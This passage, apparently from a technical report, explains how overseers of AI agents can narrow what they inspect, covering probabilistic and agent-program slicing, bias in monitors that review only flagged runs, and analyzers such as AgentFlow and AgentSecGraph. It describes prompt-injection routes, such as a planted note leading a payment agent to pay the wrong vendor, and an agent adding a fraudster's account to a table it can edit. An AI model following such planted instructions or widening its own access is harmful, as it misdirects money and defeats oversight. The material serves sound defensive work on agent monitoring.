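An overseer may want to know how often an agent makes a mistake, as well as whether it can make one. Slicing for rates uses probabilistic programs, which contain random draws and "observe" statements. An observe statement discards every run that fails a condition, and the program's result is the distribution of outcomes among the remaining runs.

*Slicing Probabilistic Programs* (Hur, Nori and colleagues, 2014) starts with two fair coins. The four combinations of heads and tails each have probability 1/4. If an observe statement requires at least one head, three combinations remain, with probability 1/3 each. The coins are no longer independent, because if the first shows tails, the second must show heads.

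Ordinary slicing misses this kind of link. Hur and colleagues' main example is a model of a student with five yes/no variables. The course is hard with probability 0.6, and the student is intelligent with probability 0.7. Both affect the grade:

| | Easy course | Hard course |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 0.9 chance of a good grade | 0.5 |
| Not intelligent | 0.3 | 0.05 |

A student with a good grade has a 0.4 chance of getting a good reference letter, and a student with a bad grade has a 0.1 chance. An intelligent student has a 0.95 chance of a high test score, and any other student has a 0.2 chance.

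The test score depends only on intelligence, so the ordinary slice drops the course, the grade and the letter. This slice returns a high score with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 72.5%, which is correct for all students. If the program observes a good letter before it returns the score, the ordinary slice stays the same and still gives 72.5%, because no data or control dependency leads from the letter to the score.

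We can find the correct answer by following 10,000 students. An intelligent student gets a good grade with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, and therefore a good letter with probability 0.66 × 0.4 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.298. By the same calculation, the other students get a good grade with probability 0.15 and a good letter with probability 0.145.

| | Students | With a good letter | With a good letter and a high score |
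|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 7,000 | 2,086 | 1,982 |
| Not intelligent | 3,000 | 435 | 87 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,521 | 2,069 |

Among students with a good letter, 2,069 of 2,521 (about 82.1%) have a high score. A good letter is evidence of intelligence, which affects the score, though the letter itself does not affect the score.

Given a good letter, even the difficulty of the course affects the probability that the student is intelligent. Without the letter, that probability is 70% whether the course is hard or easy. With it, the probability is 83.5% if the course was hard and 82.0% if it was easy, because a good grade in a hard course is stronger evidence of intelligence. Hur and colleagues conclude that the only correct slice for this program is the whole program.

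They call the missing link observe dependence. If an observed variable z depends on both x and y, and the result depends on y, then x belongs in the slice too. The slicer applies this rule along with data and control dependence until it finds nothing new to add. In the example, z is the letter, y is intelligence and x is the difficulty of the course.

Observation can also make a slice smaller. If the program observes a bad grade and returns the letter, the probability of a good letter is 0.1 whatever the course or the student was like, so the slice needs only the draw of the letter. Similarly, if an overseer of version 1 looks only at runs in which the vendor id was Alder's, the extraction code has no further effect on the account paid.

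### When the filter can be dropped

An observe statement discards runs that fail its condition. *A Theory of Slicing for Probabilistic Control-Flow Graphs* (Amtoft and Banerjee, 2017) shows that deleting one is safe when the statement and everything it depends on form a set that shares nothing with the slice. The variables in the two sets are then statistically independent, so discarding runs does not change the distribution of the result.

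For example, suppose a program draws x and y independently, each equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and returns x. Observing that y is at least 2 discards half the runs, but each value of x still has probability 1/4, so the slicer can delete the observation statement. Observing that x + y is at least 5 leaves only the pairs (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3). Now x is 3 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so deleting the statement would give the wrong answer.

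An endless loop works like an observe statement when we count only the runs that finish. If the program gets stuck whenever x is 2 or 3, every finished run has x equal to 0 or 1. Amtoft and Banerjee allow the slicer to delete a loop that ends with probability 1, even if it might take a long time. In one of their examples, when x is 2 or 3, the program keeps drawing a number from 0 to 3 until it gets a 3. It will get one eventually, so the loop doesn't exclude any runs.

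However, agents usually have a time limit, which makes this rule less useful to an overseer. If the program had to stop after three draws, 42% of the runs that entered the loop would not finish. The values 2 and 3 would then make up about 37% of finished runs instead of 50%.

### Rates from flagged or finished runs

An overseer who reviews only flagged runs conditions on the flag. Suppose version 1 of the invoice agent handles 1,000 payments, of which 100 have an unclear invoice. The extraction code picks the wrong vendor for 20 of these and makes no mistakes on clear invoices, so the true error rate is 2%. The calendar shows that one payment in ten is due the next day, independently of the invoice. A monitor flags a payment if its invoice is unclear or it is due the next day.

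| | Payments | Wrong vendor | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear invoice, due next day | 10 | 2 | yes |
| Unclear invoice, not due | 90 | 18 | yes |
| Clear invoice, due next day | 90 | 0 | yes |
| Clear invoice, not due | 810 | 0 | no |

Of the 190 flagged payments the overseer sees, 20 (10.5%) are wrong. Applying that rate to all payments would overstate the error rate fivefold. The calendar is outside the cone of influence and has no effect on which account the agent pays. Yet among the flagged payments, urgent ones look safer, because 2% of those due the next day are wrong, compared with 20% of the rest.

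The cone accurately captured what can change a payment. But to interpret a rate calculated from flagged payments, the overseer also needs to know how the monitor chooses them and what it reads, so the calendar is back in scope. A simpler solution is to review a random sample of all payments.

Counting only finished runs can cause the same problem. For example, the average run length in *Interlock* leaves out runs that did not end normally, which may have been quite different. Whether the omission matters depends on why those runs stopped.

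In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a test the institute ran in which models tried to break into a simulated company network. Both models succeeded in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one. Leaving out that run introduces no bias if the problem really was unrelated, but if the model had caused it by getting stuck or breaking the network, the run should have counted as a failure, making GPT-6 Astra's success rate 11 out of 12.

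An overseer who doesn't know why some runs didn't finish can still calculate limits on the error rate. If 5% of an agent's runs don't finish and 2% of the finished ones contain an error, the error rate over all runs is at least 1.9% (if no unfinished run contained an error) and at most 6.9% (if every one did).

Finding a limit that holds for each case separately can also help. Schröer and colleagues describe a network that sends each packet along one of two routes, chosen at random. One route always delivers, and the other loses one packet in 2,000. They show that at least 99% of packets arrive by using a slice that drops the random choice and treats the route as a free input. Both routes meet the target, so the result holds however the network chooses between them. In the invoice example, the error rate is 20% for unclear invoices and zero for clear ones, so the expected rate cannot exceed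 20% in any group selected only by invoice clarity and the calendar. It can exceed 20% in a group selected by the outcome, such as payments that led to a complaint.

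## Agents with written plans and agents built on a language model

Researchers applied slicing to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents well before agents ran on language models. A BDI agent's programmers write out in advance what it may do and when. Its beliefs are the facts it has stored, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the goals for which it has already selected a plan.

A BDI program is mostly a list of plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event that starts it), a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a series of steps. A step can perform an action, set a new goal, or add or delete a belief. Every condition names the beliefs it tests, so a slicer can find the dependencies by reading the plans, much as it would read a circuit's equations.

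### Slicing a list of plans

Suppose the invoice agent consisted of four plans, where "listed" is the belief that the vendor is in the vendor table:

| Plan | Trigger | Condition | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | an invoice arrives | "listed" is among the beliefs | pay the vendor |
| B | an invoice arrives | "listed" is not among the beliefs | ask a clerk to approve the vendor |
| C | the clerk approves the vendor | – | add the belief "listed" |
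| D | the month ends | – | email a summary |

The property is that whenever the agent pays, it believes "listed".

*State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2004) turns such a program into a graph with a node for each trigger, condition and step. Arrows lead from a plan's trigger to its condition and steps, and from a step that sets a goal to the plans that the goal triggers. Other arrows, called belief links, lead from each step that changes a belief to each condition that tests it. In the example, a belief link leads from the step in plan C to the condition of plan A.

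The graph also needs rules that list the changes each action can cause in the environment. Here, asking the clerk can result in an approval, so the graph has a path from the step in plan B to the trigger of plan C.

The slicer then finds the nodes that directly affect the property, which are the payment in plan A and the step in plan C that adds "listed". It marks every plan whose trigger has a path to one of these nodes. Plans A and C contain the nodes, and plan B has a path to one through the clerk. Plan D has no such path, so the slicer deletes it. If the environment rules omitted the clerk's reply, the slicer would delete B as well, and the checker would never examine the payments that follow an approval.

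The relevant nodes depend on the property being checked. If the property is that the agent *desires* a goal, only the steps that set the goal matter, and the slicer may delete the plan for achieving it. The slicer must keep the plan if the property is that the agent *intends* the goal.

Bordini and colleagues tested the method on a simplified Mars rover with 25 plans. They first checked that whenever the rover places its spectrometer arm on a rock, it believes it is in the correct position. The slice for this property left out four plans for sending data to Earth, because they only run later, and this cut checking time by 25.6% and memory by 33%. Slicing for a property about sending the data removed just one plan, which reacts to ordinary rocks along the way, but still saved about 26% of the time and 21% of the memory. With that plan in place, the rover could start approaching new rocks during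 a transmission, so the checker had to examine all the resulting combinations.

The slicer built into the model checker SPIN did not reduce the state space at all. The agent had been translated into SPIN's language, and the translation probably hid the boundaries between plans. So a slicer may remove nothing because of how the agent is described, even if parts of the agent are irrelevant.

*Property-based slicing for agent verification* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2009) gives a fuller account of slicing and shows that it is correct for the agent language AgentSpeak. The slice and the original program go through the same relevant states in the same order, though they may stay in a state for different numbers of steps. The paper reports a 61% cut in run time for one property. *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs* (Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2012) adapts slicing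 to another agent language, GOAL, and reports that it performs about as well as on conventional programs.

### A quick check of the wrong agent

Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification*, developed a finer method for a language called Gwendolen. It accounts for the order of steps and can remove single steps as well as whole plans. It keeps steps that directly affect the property or change a belief that a later relevant step depends on. It replaces other steps with "skip", which does nothing, then tidies up the skips.

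The newer method was compared with the older one on two programs, a cruise control agent and a satellite agent. The cruise control property was that whenever the car accelerates, the agent believes it is safe. The satellite property was that if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken.

| Program | No slicing | Older method | Newer method |
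|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 9 plans, 12.388 s | 3 plans, 5.116 s | 6 plans, 5.26 s |
| Satellites | 35 plans, about 38 min, 117,554 states | 24 plans, no improvement | 24 plans, about 27 min, 67,670 states |

Winikoff and colleagues found that, on cruise control, the older method had removed plans that were essential to running the agent, including one that stops the agent from pursuing its goal once it has reached it. The older method's slightly better time of 5.116 seconds was therefore for checking a different agent. The 2009 correctness result was for AgentSpeak, and Gwendolen has features that the older method did not clearly cover, such as goals that the agent keeps pursuing until it believes it has achieved them.

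Winikoff and colleagues did not formally prove the newer method correct either, but argued informally for each step and left the proof for later. They also did some of the slicing by hand and worked with only two programs.

One of its simplifications, merging "skip, pay" into "pay", is safe only if the environment's response does not depend on how many actions the agent has performed. Suppose a bank locks an account after three balance requests. A slicer may remove the requests because the agent never uses the balances, but the third request would have blocked the payment. Many online services limit requests in this way. The condition holds if the model of the environment allows any response at any time, because the model then includes a lockout whether or not the agent made the requests.

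### What a language model does to the graph

A BDI plan's condition lists the beliefs it tests, whereas a language model's rule takes the whole context as input because of a mechanism called causal attention.

A model processes text as tokens and keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each one. It updates the states in a series of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the state of the current token. The model computes a score s for every token it can read, and turns the scores into shares:

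share of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

"Causal" means that a token can read itself and earlier tokens, but not later ones.

Two features of this formula matter for dependencies. The exponential is always positive, so every token gets a share above zero, though a computer may round a tiny share down to zero. Each token's exponential is also in the denominator, so every token affects the shares of all the others. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their shares are about 79%, 11% and 11%. Adding a fourth token with a score of 0 reduces the first token's share to about 71%, though its score is unchanged.

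The model reads the whole context, then writes its output one token at a time, with each new token becoming part of the context for the next. Every output token can therefore depend on every token before it, including any reasoning the model has written. Moving the notes file to the beginning or end of the context doesn't take it out of the cone.

In version 2 of the invoice agent, the model writes the account number itself. The backward search starts at the account paid and immediately adds all five items in the context, leaving out only the unused vendor id.

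The search then continues to the inputs of those five items, including the earlier runs in which the agent wrote the notes file. A fuller description would add the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the random draw. A static cone therefore doesn't usefully narrow what the overseer of version 2 must inspect.

### Can depend and does depend

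The cone is an over-approximation, so some of what it contains may have no effect on a trained model's behavior. Whether this happens is a separate question, and only part of it has a definite answer.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard language model, any two different prompts almost certainly produce different states at the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. They treat the distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. The second case holds because some weights separate the two prompts, for example by making one attention head attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Random starting weights therefore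 have zero probability of being in the set where the distance is zero, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same final state. The theorem has exceptions, such as models with rounded weights (quantization) or with two words deliberately given the same representation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the result from internal states to the probabilities of the next token.

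The model's output depends on the notes file, in the strict sense used for dependency graphs, if any edit to the file changes those probabilities. Suppose the model gives a particular first token a probability of 99.90% with one version of the notes and 99.91% with another. With the same random draw, the two versions lead to different tokens about once in 10,000 draws. The strict definition counts that as a dependency, but it would also count nearly every other edit to the context as one, so the overseer can't use it to identify the edits that matter. A different first token might also change only the wording around the account number, while the overseer wants to know whether any possible notes file could change the account.

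Research on verifying neural networks has a precise version of that question. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) defines a set of inputs as sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same predicted class, however the other inputs vary. A common way to find such a set is to start with every input fixed and try freeing a few at a time. Each time, a verifier tries to prove that the prediction cannot change. The inputs stay free if it succeeds and are fixed again if it doesn't.

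For the invoice agent, the overseer would fix the invoice and vendor table and ask for a proof that the account is the same for every possible notes file. That is far beyond current tools. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every case, although verifiers have improved a lot. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), it is possible to find the best set of inputs that guarantees the output for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, a simple kind of artificial neuron. For larger networks, tools can find only sets that are sufficient but may include unnecessary inputs. An overseer could accept those, because the extra inputs don't invalidate the guarantee. But language models are vastly larger, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes their black-box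 nature as a fundamental challenge for certification.

The number of cases is also enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible notes files of 1,000 tokens. Even a successful proof would cover only one invoice and one vendor table. Some proofs cover even less. The guarantees in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), for example, apply only to changes within a limited distance of the original input.

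A faster verifier might not help the overseer of version 2. A model that can follow written instructions can probably also follow some of the instructions in the notes file, such as the line about Alder's new bank. If it can, the claim of independence is false, so there is no proof to find.

### Text on another subject can change the answer

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 show why an overseer without a proof can't safely skip information just because it's about a different subject. For example, an overseer might assume that the calendar can't affect which bank account the agent pays, because it has nothing to do with bank accounts.

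In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless, made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. The strongest models' average accuracy changed little, by at most 0.9 percentage points on any test for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4. But accuracy on some questions changed much more, in both directions. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points, while its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 10 points. GPT-5.4's accuracy on its worst-affected tenth fell by 26.2 points. The largest such fall in the study was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3 on a science test. These falls exclude the estimated effect of random variation.

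Even ten meaningless tokens had an effect. The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models was zero on MMLU-Pro. An overseer who had identified which invoices were sensitive to extra text would have to test them again after switching models.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on tasks closer to an agent's work. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.8 on simulated retail tasks that require tools. Adding an unrelated document to the context reduced the score to 70.4, and adding an unrelated chat history reduced it to 40.0. The chat message in the invoice agent's context is similar material. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, however, and newer ones may be less affected.

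The two studies disagree about whether more reasoning helps. Zhang and colleagues found that it usually reduced the effect without removing it, while Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues used meaningful text, which a model can work into its reasoning more easily than made-up words.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked inside smaller open models for the cause. Their example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". They measured the change in the model's score for "Berlin" after adding a sentence in front:

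| Added sentence | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

When the score of "Berlin" falls by 2.3, its odds relative to any word whose score stays the same drop to about a tenth of what they were. "Berlin" may still be the most likely answer, but in this example the longer sentence about computers lowered its score almost as much as a false statement about Germany did.

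An overseer with access to the model's internals can't safely skip text just because its attention share is low. Kukreja and colleagues found that text can have an effect without much direct attention from the parts of the model that matter. Some attention heads in the middle layers mostly gave little attention to unrelated text. When the researchers blocked all the middle-layer heads from attending directly to the added text, the score for the correct answer rose by at most 0.17. When they replaced those heads' outputs with the outputs from a run without the text, they recovered 41% to 90% of the drop in score. The text had evidently influenced those heads indirectly, through states that earlier layers had already changed.

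Other evidence suggests that subject does matter. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked small models for the code. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, one model's accuracy stayed at or above 96%. When the filler consisted of similar statements about secret codes, some of them giving the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Subject is therefore a useful guide to the greatest risks, and an overseer with limited time should read the notes about bank details before the calendar. But Liu measured average accuracy on one artificial task, and Zhang and colleagues' results show that an average can hide large variation.

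Text that the model cannot read may still affect its answers. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell by at least 7.9% when 30,000 tokens of filler were hidden from attention but left a gap of the same length. Liu disputes that length itself was the cause, because performance on the retrieval task fell by 46 percentage points with hidden filler but did not fall when the same filler was visible. The likely problem is that models rarely see such gaps in training. On either explanation, the length of the hidden text changed the answers, so blanking out a document but keeping its place in the context doesn't remove it from the cone.

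Overseers can estimate how often the document affects the payment by deleting it and rerunning the agent. But no number of reruns can rule out that some other wording of the document would have changed the payment.

### Treating the model's output as a free input

Hardware engineers can soundly leave out a component that is too complicated to analyze by replacing it with an output that can take any value. *Symbolic Localization Reduction with Reconstruction Layering and Backtracking* (Barner, Geist and Gringauze, 2002) credits this method, called localization reduction, to Robert Kurshan. Unlike cone-of-influence reduction, it can remove parts of the model that affect the property being checked.

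The method works in a loop:

1. Choose which variables keep their update rules, and make the others free inputs.
2. Check the property on the reduced model. If it passes, it holds for the full model too, and the work is done.
3. If it fails, look for a matching run in the full model. If there is one, the violation is real.
4. If there isn't, the failure was a false alarm. Restore some of the missing rules and return to step 2.

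As with the free inputs in the PowerPC tests, the free variables can take every value that the real ones could. So if a claim about every run, such as "the agent never pays an unlisted account", holds in the reduced model, it also holds in the full one. The method can't show that a certain run is possible, such as one in which Alder gets paid, because the reduced model also has runs that could never happen.

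Freeing variables can make the system much smaller, but the checker must then allow for every value those variables could take. Baumgartner and Mony (2005), in *Maximal Input Reduction of Sequential Netlists via Synergistic Reparameterization and Localization Strategies*, applied localization to a memory management unit. This reduced the number of registers, which store the unit's state, by a factor of 43, but increased the number of inputs by a factor of 29, to 2,054. They had to combine localization with other reductions to finish the check.

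For an overseer, the language model is the component to cut out of the dependency analysis. The overseer treats its output as a free input, as if an attacker could choose it, and so doesn't need to know what the model read or why it produced that output. Some designs for isolating agents from untrusted text use the same idea.

Whether this helps depends on how the output is used. In version 2, the output is the account number, so a free output lets the agent pay any account. Both properties fail, and the only rule left to restore is the model itself. In version 3, the model chooses a vendor id and ordinary code looks up the account.

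| | Static cone of the account paid | What remains when the model's output is free |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | account paid, invoice text, vendor table, calendar, notes file, chat message | account paid, with any value |
| Version 3 | all seven variables | account paid, vendor table, and a vendor id with any value |

Version 3 has the largest static cone of the three versions, but also a small piece of code between the model and the money.

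### The weak property holds for any vendor id

Suppose the vendor table lists Alder as V1 with account 1111 and Birch as V2 with account 2222, and the invoice is from Alder. The model could produce any text at all:

| Model's output | Account paid | Weak property: account is in the table | Strong property: account is that of the vendor named in the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1111 | holds | holds |
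| V2 | 2222 | holds | fails |
| V9 | none | holds | holds |
| "Pay account 9999" | none | holds | holds |

(Both properties are about payments, so a run without a payment can't violate them.)

The weak property holds for every output, not just these four, because the code either pays a listed account or makes no payment. This argument doesn't depend on the invoice text, calendar, notes file or chat message, so the overseer doesn't need to inspect them for this property. It doesn't depend on the model's weights or instructions either, so the company can change models without repeating the check.

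The overseer still has to inspect the lookup code, because the argument assumes that it works as described. The code must return only the account that matches the id it receives, and stop if the id is unknown. A well-meaning programmer might have added a fallback that uses any account number found in the output when the lookup fails, in which case "Pay account 9999" would work.

The overseer also has to inspect whatever can write to the vendor table. If someone removes an account between the lookup and the payment, the agent pays an account that is no longer listed. If a fraudster can add an account to the table, the weak property still holds but doesn't prevent payments to the fraudster.

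This includes the model itself. The analysis has to treat all of the model's outputs as free, not just the vendor id. If one of the agent's tools can edit the vendor table, the model could add account 9999 as V3 and then choose V3. The table is then no longer separate from the model, and the overseer needs another control, such as a person who approves new vendors. Version 3 gives the model no such tool, but a real agent may have dozens, and the overseer has to check what each one can write to.

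The weak property also allows the agent to pay Birch twice or to pay the wrong amount. Preventing each of these errors requires a separate property and code to enforce it.

### The strong property does not

The second row of the table violates the strong property, because the agent pays Birch for Alder's invoice. Under localization reduction, the overseer must next check whether this could really happen. To do this, the overseer has to restore the rule that was cut out and try to show that the model never chooses V2 for an invoice from Alder.

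Engineers can restore a circuit's missing logic a few gates at a time, and they often need only a small part of it. The agent's missing rule is a single language model that reads everything in its context, so restoring it brings back the invoice text, calendar, notes file and chat message, and the cone again contains all seven variables. The failure may also be real, since a planted note saying that Birch now handles Alder's billing could lead the model to choose V2.

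The overseer could instead add more code, for example to search the invoice for the name of every vendor in the table and pay only if exactly one appears and the model has chosen that vendor. If "the vendor named in the invoice" means the only listed vendor whose name appears there, the strong property now holds whatever the model outputs. The overseer still doesn't have to inspect the calendar, notes file or chat message, but now has to inspect the invoice text and the search code. However, the code can now identify the right vendor without the model, so the agent is close to version 1, and a person has to handle every invoice that names two vendors or misspells one.

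## Dependency graphs recovered from an agent's code and logs

The invoice agent comes with a table that lists each rule and everything the rule reads. Real agents rarely have such a table, so the overseer has to recover the dependencies from the agent's source code or from logs of its runs. The overseer may then fail to find every update rule, which would violate premise 1, or every input to a rule, which would violate premise 2. Any input the overseer misses becomes a hidden coupling.

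### Agents, tools and memory as a graph

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the loop and lets them declare an agent's model, instructions and tools in a few lines of code. Ordinary program analysis misses much of what these declarations do. For example, when a developer gives an agent a list of tools, the framework calls them later if the model's output includes a call to them, and no line of the developer's program does.

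Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, describe an analyzer that recovers such links from source code. Its graph has six types of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (mainly tools), memory, and control policies such as a required approval. It has three types of edge:

| Edge | What it records |
|---|---|
| Component | which model, prompt, tools and memory belong to an agent |
| Control flow | which tools an agent can call and which other agents it can hand the task to, including any approval needed first |
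| Data flow | where information can go: from prompts to agents, from agents to tools and back, between agents, and into and out of memory |

In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand its task to a second agent, which can send email after someone approves. The two agents also share a memory. No function call in the program leads from the web search to the email, but the graph has a path from one to the other through the two agents.

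AgentFlow can't predict what a model will do, so its graph includes every transfer that the program permits. It allows for an agent using anything it receives and calling any tool it has. This is the cautious response to premise 1, since nobody can write out the model's rule. An overseer who searches the graph backward should follow the component edges as well as the data-flow edges. A data-flow edge from a tool covers only the tool's results, but the tool's description can influence the model even if the model never calls it.

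Premise 2 is harder to meet, because AgentFlow finds only the links it has been programmed to recognize. It covers 143 constructs in five frameworks, from 15 in CrewAI to 48 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and it analyzes only Python code. Someone has to update it whenever a framework changes, and it is less effective on structures developers design themselves.

Wang, Hou and colleagues compared AgentFlow with two other analyzers on 60 projects. AgentFlow found a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project. Agentic Radar found 2.5 nodes and 2 edges and failed on 29 of the projects, while Agent-Wiz found 4 nodes and no edges. AgentFlow found 1,222 data-flow edges, and the other two found none. An overseer who relied on Agent-Wiz would get a very small scope, but only because its graph has so many gaps. A small scope is reassuring only if there is a separate reason to believe that the graph is complete.

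### The risks that AgentFlow missed

Wang, Hou and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 agent programs from GitHub to look for prompt-to-tool risks. These are paths by which text in a prompt can reach an agent and influence what the agent passes to a sensitive tool. They found 4,357 such paths in 238 programs (4.4%). The most common type, found in 129 of the programs, led to a tool that sends information out.

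Two authors then checked 100 of these reports by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but AgentFlow misjudged the tool at the end of it. For example, it treated some read-only file tools as able to change files, and some restricted calculators as able to run any code. So 98 of the 100 paths were real, which is a good result for an overseer looking for dependencies rather than vulnerabilities.

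The same paper also describes a check of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk. AgentFlow had missed a real risk in nine of them. Most of the misses came from code that developers had written themselves, such as wrappers around commands, and from tools that the program attaches while running. If the sample is representative, the true rate of such misses is probably between 5% and 16%. Misses matter more to an overseer than the false alarms do, because an overseer who skipped the prompts whenever AgentFlow found no path would have overlooked the risk in those nine agents.

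AgentFlow also treats each tool as a single node and doesn't analyze the code inside it. If a developer builds versions 2 and 3 of the invoice agent with a framework, the two graphs look the same, with a path from the notes file through the model to the payment. But the weak property holds only in version 3, because of the lookup code inside the payment tool. To see the difference, the overseer has to analyze the tool's code, for example with a program slicer. The overseer may also have to do this when one tool writes a file that another reads, since the link between the tools may appear only in their code.

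### Tracing back from a sensitive operation

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) takes an approach closer to program slicing. Its analyzer, AgentSecGraph, first lists the operations in a program that could affect security, such as running a command, writing a file or sending a message. It then traces the values each operation uses back through the code to check for a source that the agent or an outsider can influence. Finally, it draws a small graph for each operation, which also shows possible guards such as a list of permitted commands.

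Cui ran it on 67 repositories of agent code, which took 51 minutes on a laptop. It found 23,866 sensitive operations and recovered a dependency on such a source for 9,821 of them (41.15%). An overseer might hope to treat the other 14,045 (58.85%) as independent of anything the agent reads.

Cui gives an example of three tools that all run a command. The first passes the agent's input straight to the command. The second replaces the input with a constant before the command runs, so the input cannot affect the command. The third checks the input against a list of permitted values before using it. AgentSecGraph correctly ends its trace at the constant in the second tool and reports no dependency. However, it also reports no dependency when it fails to trace a value, and the 58.85% includes both kinds of case.

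The results for different types of operation suggest that it often loses track:

| Operation | Number found | Share with a recovered dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Write a file | 5,013 | 84.14% |
| Read a file | 4,182 | 65.28% |
| Run a command | 2,722 | 34.28% |
| Call an external tool | 5,344 | 11.28% |
| Control a browser | 588 | 1.87% |

Developers usually give an agent a browser so that the model can decide which pages to open and what to type. Many of the 98% of browser operations that seem independent of those decisions probably do depend on them, through routes that AgentSecGraph can't follow. Cui also warns that the differences partly reflect the analyzer's rules and the way people write each kind of code.

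AgentSecGraph has a known weakness in tracing JavaScript and TypeScript. For Python, it parses the code into a tree and follows each value through assignments. For the other two languages, it does something closer to a text search, without fully analyzing types, branches or aliases (different names for the same object). Suppose a program stores the model's output in `order.account` and then pays `payment.account`, where `order` and `payment` are aliases. An analyzer that follows only names can miss that the model's output determines which account is paid.

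This probably explains only part of the 58.85%, since 51 of the 67 repositories are mainly in Python and just 7 are mainly in TypeScript. The Python analysis is also incomplete, because it works locally and doesn't fully follow values from one function to another. Nobody has measured how many of the 14,045 operations are truly independent. Cui prepared a list of 344 operations to test only whether AgentSecGraph finds the sensitive operations, but the labels were incomplete and the paper gives no success rate.

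Cui makes clear that even a recovered dependency is only evidence of a possible influence. AgentSecGraph can therefore report false influences and also miss real ones, whereas the over-approximations that verification tools use make only the first kind of error. It is useful for finding operations that deserve a closer look, but it cannot show that an overseer can safely skip the rest.

### A comparison based on nine cases

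Cui also tested how much information an analyst would lose by using a simpler graph. Each of nine cases had five reference facts: the operation, its outside effect, the dependency, the trust boundary that the data crosses, and whether there is a guard. Cui counted how many of these 45 facts each graph kept.

| View | Facts kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operation only | 9 of 45 | 20.0% |
| Operation and outside effect | 18 of 45 | 40.0% |
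| Full graph | 41 of 45 | 91.1% |

The two lower scores follow from the definitions. A view that contains only the operation has one of the five facts in every case, so it must score 20%. The full graph's score depends on what AgentSecGraph recovered, but nine cases from two repositories are weak evidence of how it performs on the other 65.

The full graph lost four facts, all of them statements in the reference record that there was no guard. The graph has no way to represent that. When it shows no guard, there may be none, or the analyzer may have failed to find one.

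Dependencies have the same problem. To narrow a check, an overseer needs to know which missing edges are backed by a proof that no dependency exists. The constant in Cui's second tool is such a proof, because it shows why the input cannot matter. If the graph recorded these proofs, the overseer could exclude the proven cases and keep checking everything else. Most of the 14,045 operations might still need checking, but the overseer could safely skip the others.

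### Features that analyzers leave out on purpose

Cui lists three features of programming languages that can leave AgentSecGraph's evidence incomplete: reflection, in which a running program looks up its own functions by name; dynamic registration, in which a program adds tools while running; and metaprogramming, in which code writes or changes other code.

For example, version 1 of the invoice agent might read the name of its lookup function from a settings file, so that the company can switch to a new vendor system without editing the code. The settings file then helps determine which account the agent pays. But no line of the program names the function it will call, so an analyzer that ignores reflection would leave the settings file out of the cone.

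A sound analyzer would have to assume that the name could refer to any function in the program. That would connect the payment to nearly everything, and the result would be of little use. Designers of practical analyzers therefore often decide to ignore a few such features and over-approximate the rest. Researchers sometimes call such an analysis "soundy".

Ignoring some language features is a sensible compromise for finding bugs, because a missed bug leaves the programmer no worse off, while thousands of false alarms would make the analyzer unusable. It is much riskier for deciding what to skip, because each ignored feature can lead the overseer to skip something relevant. An overseer who uses a soundy analyzer needs a list of the features it ignores and has to search the agent's code for them. Any code that uses one should stay in scope, along with everything it might reach. If the company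 builds its own agent, it can also ban these features from the code that handles payments. That code may be short enough, at a few dozen lines, for a programmer to check by eye.

### What an agent's log records

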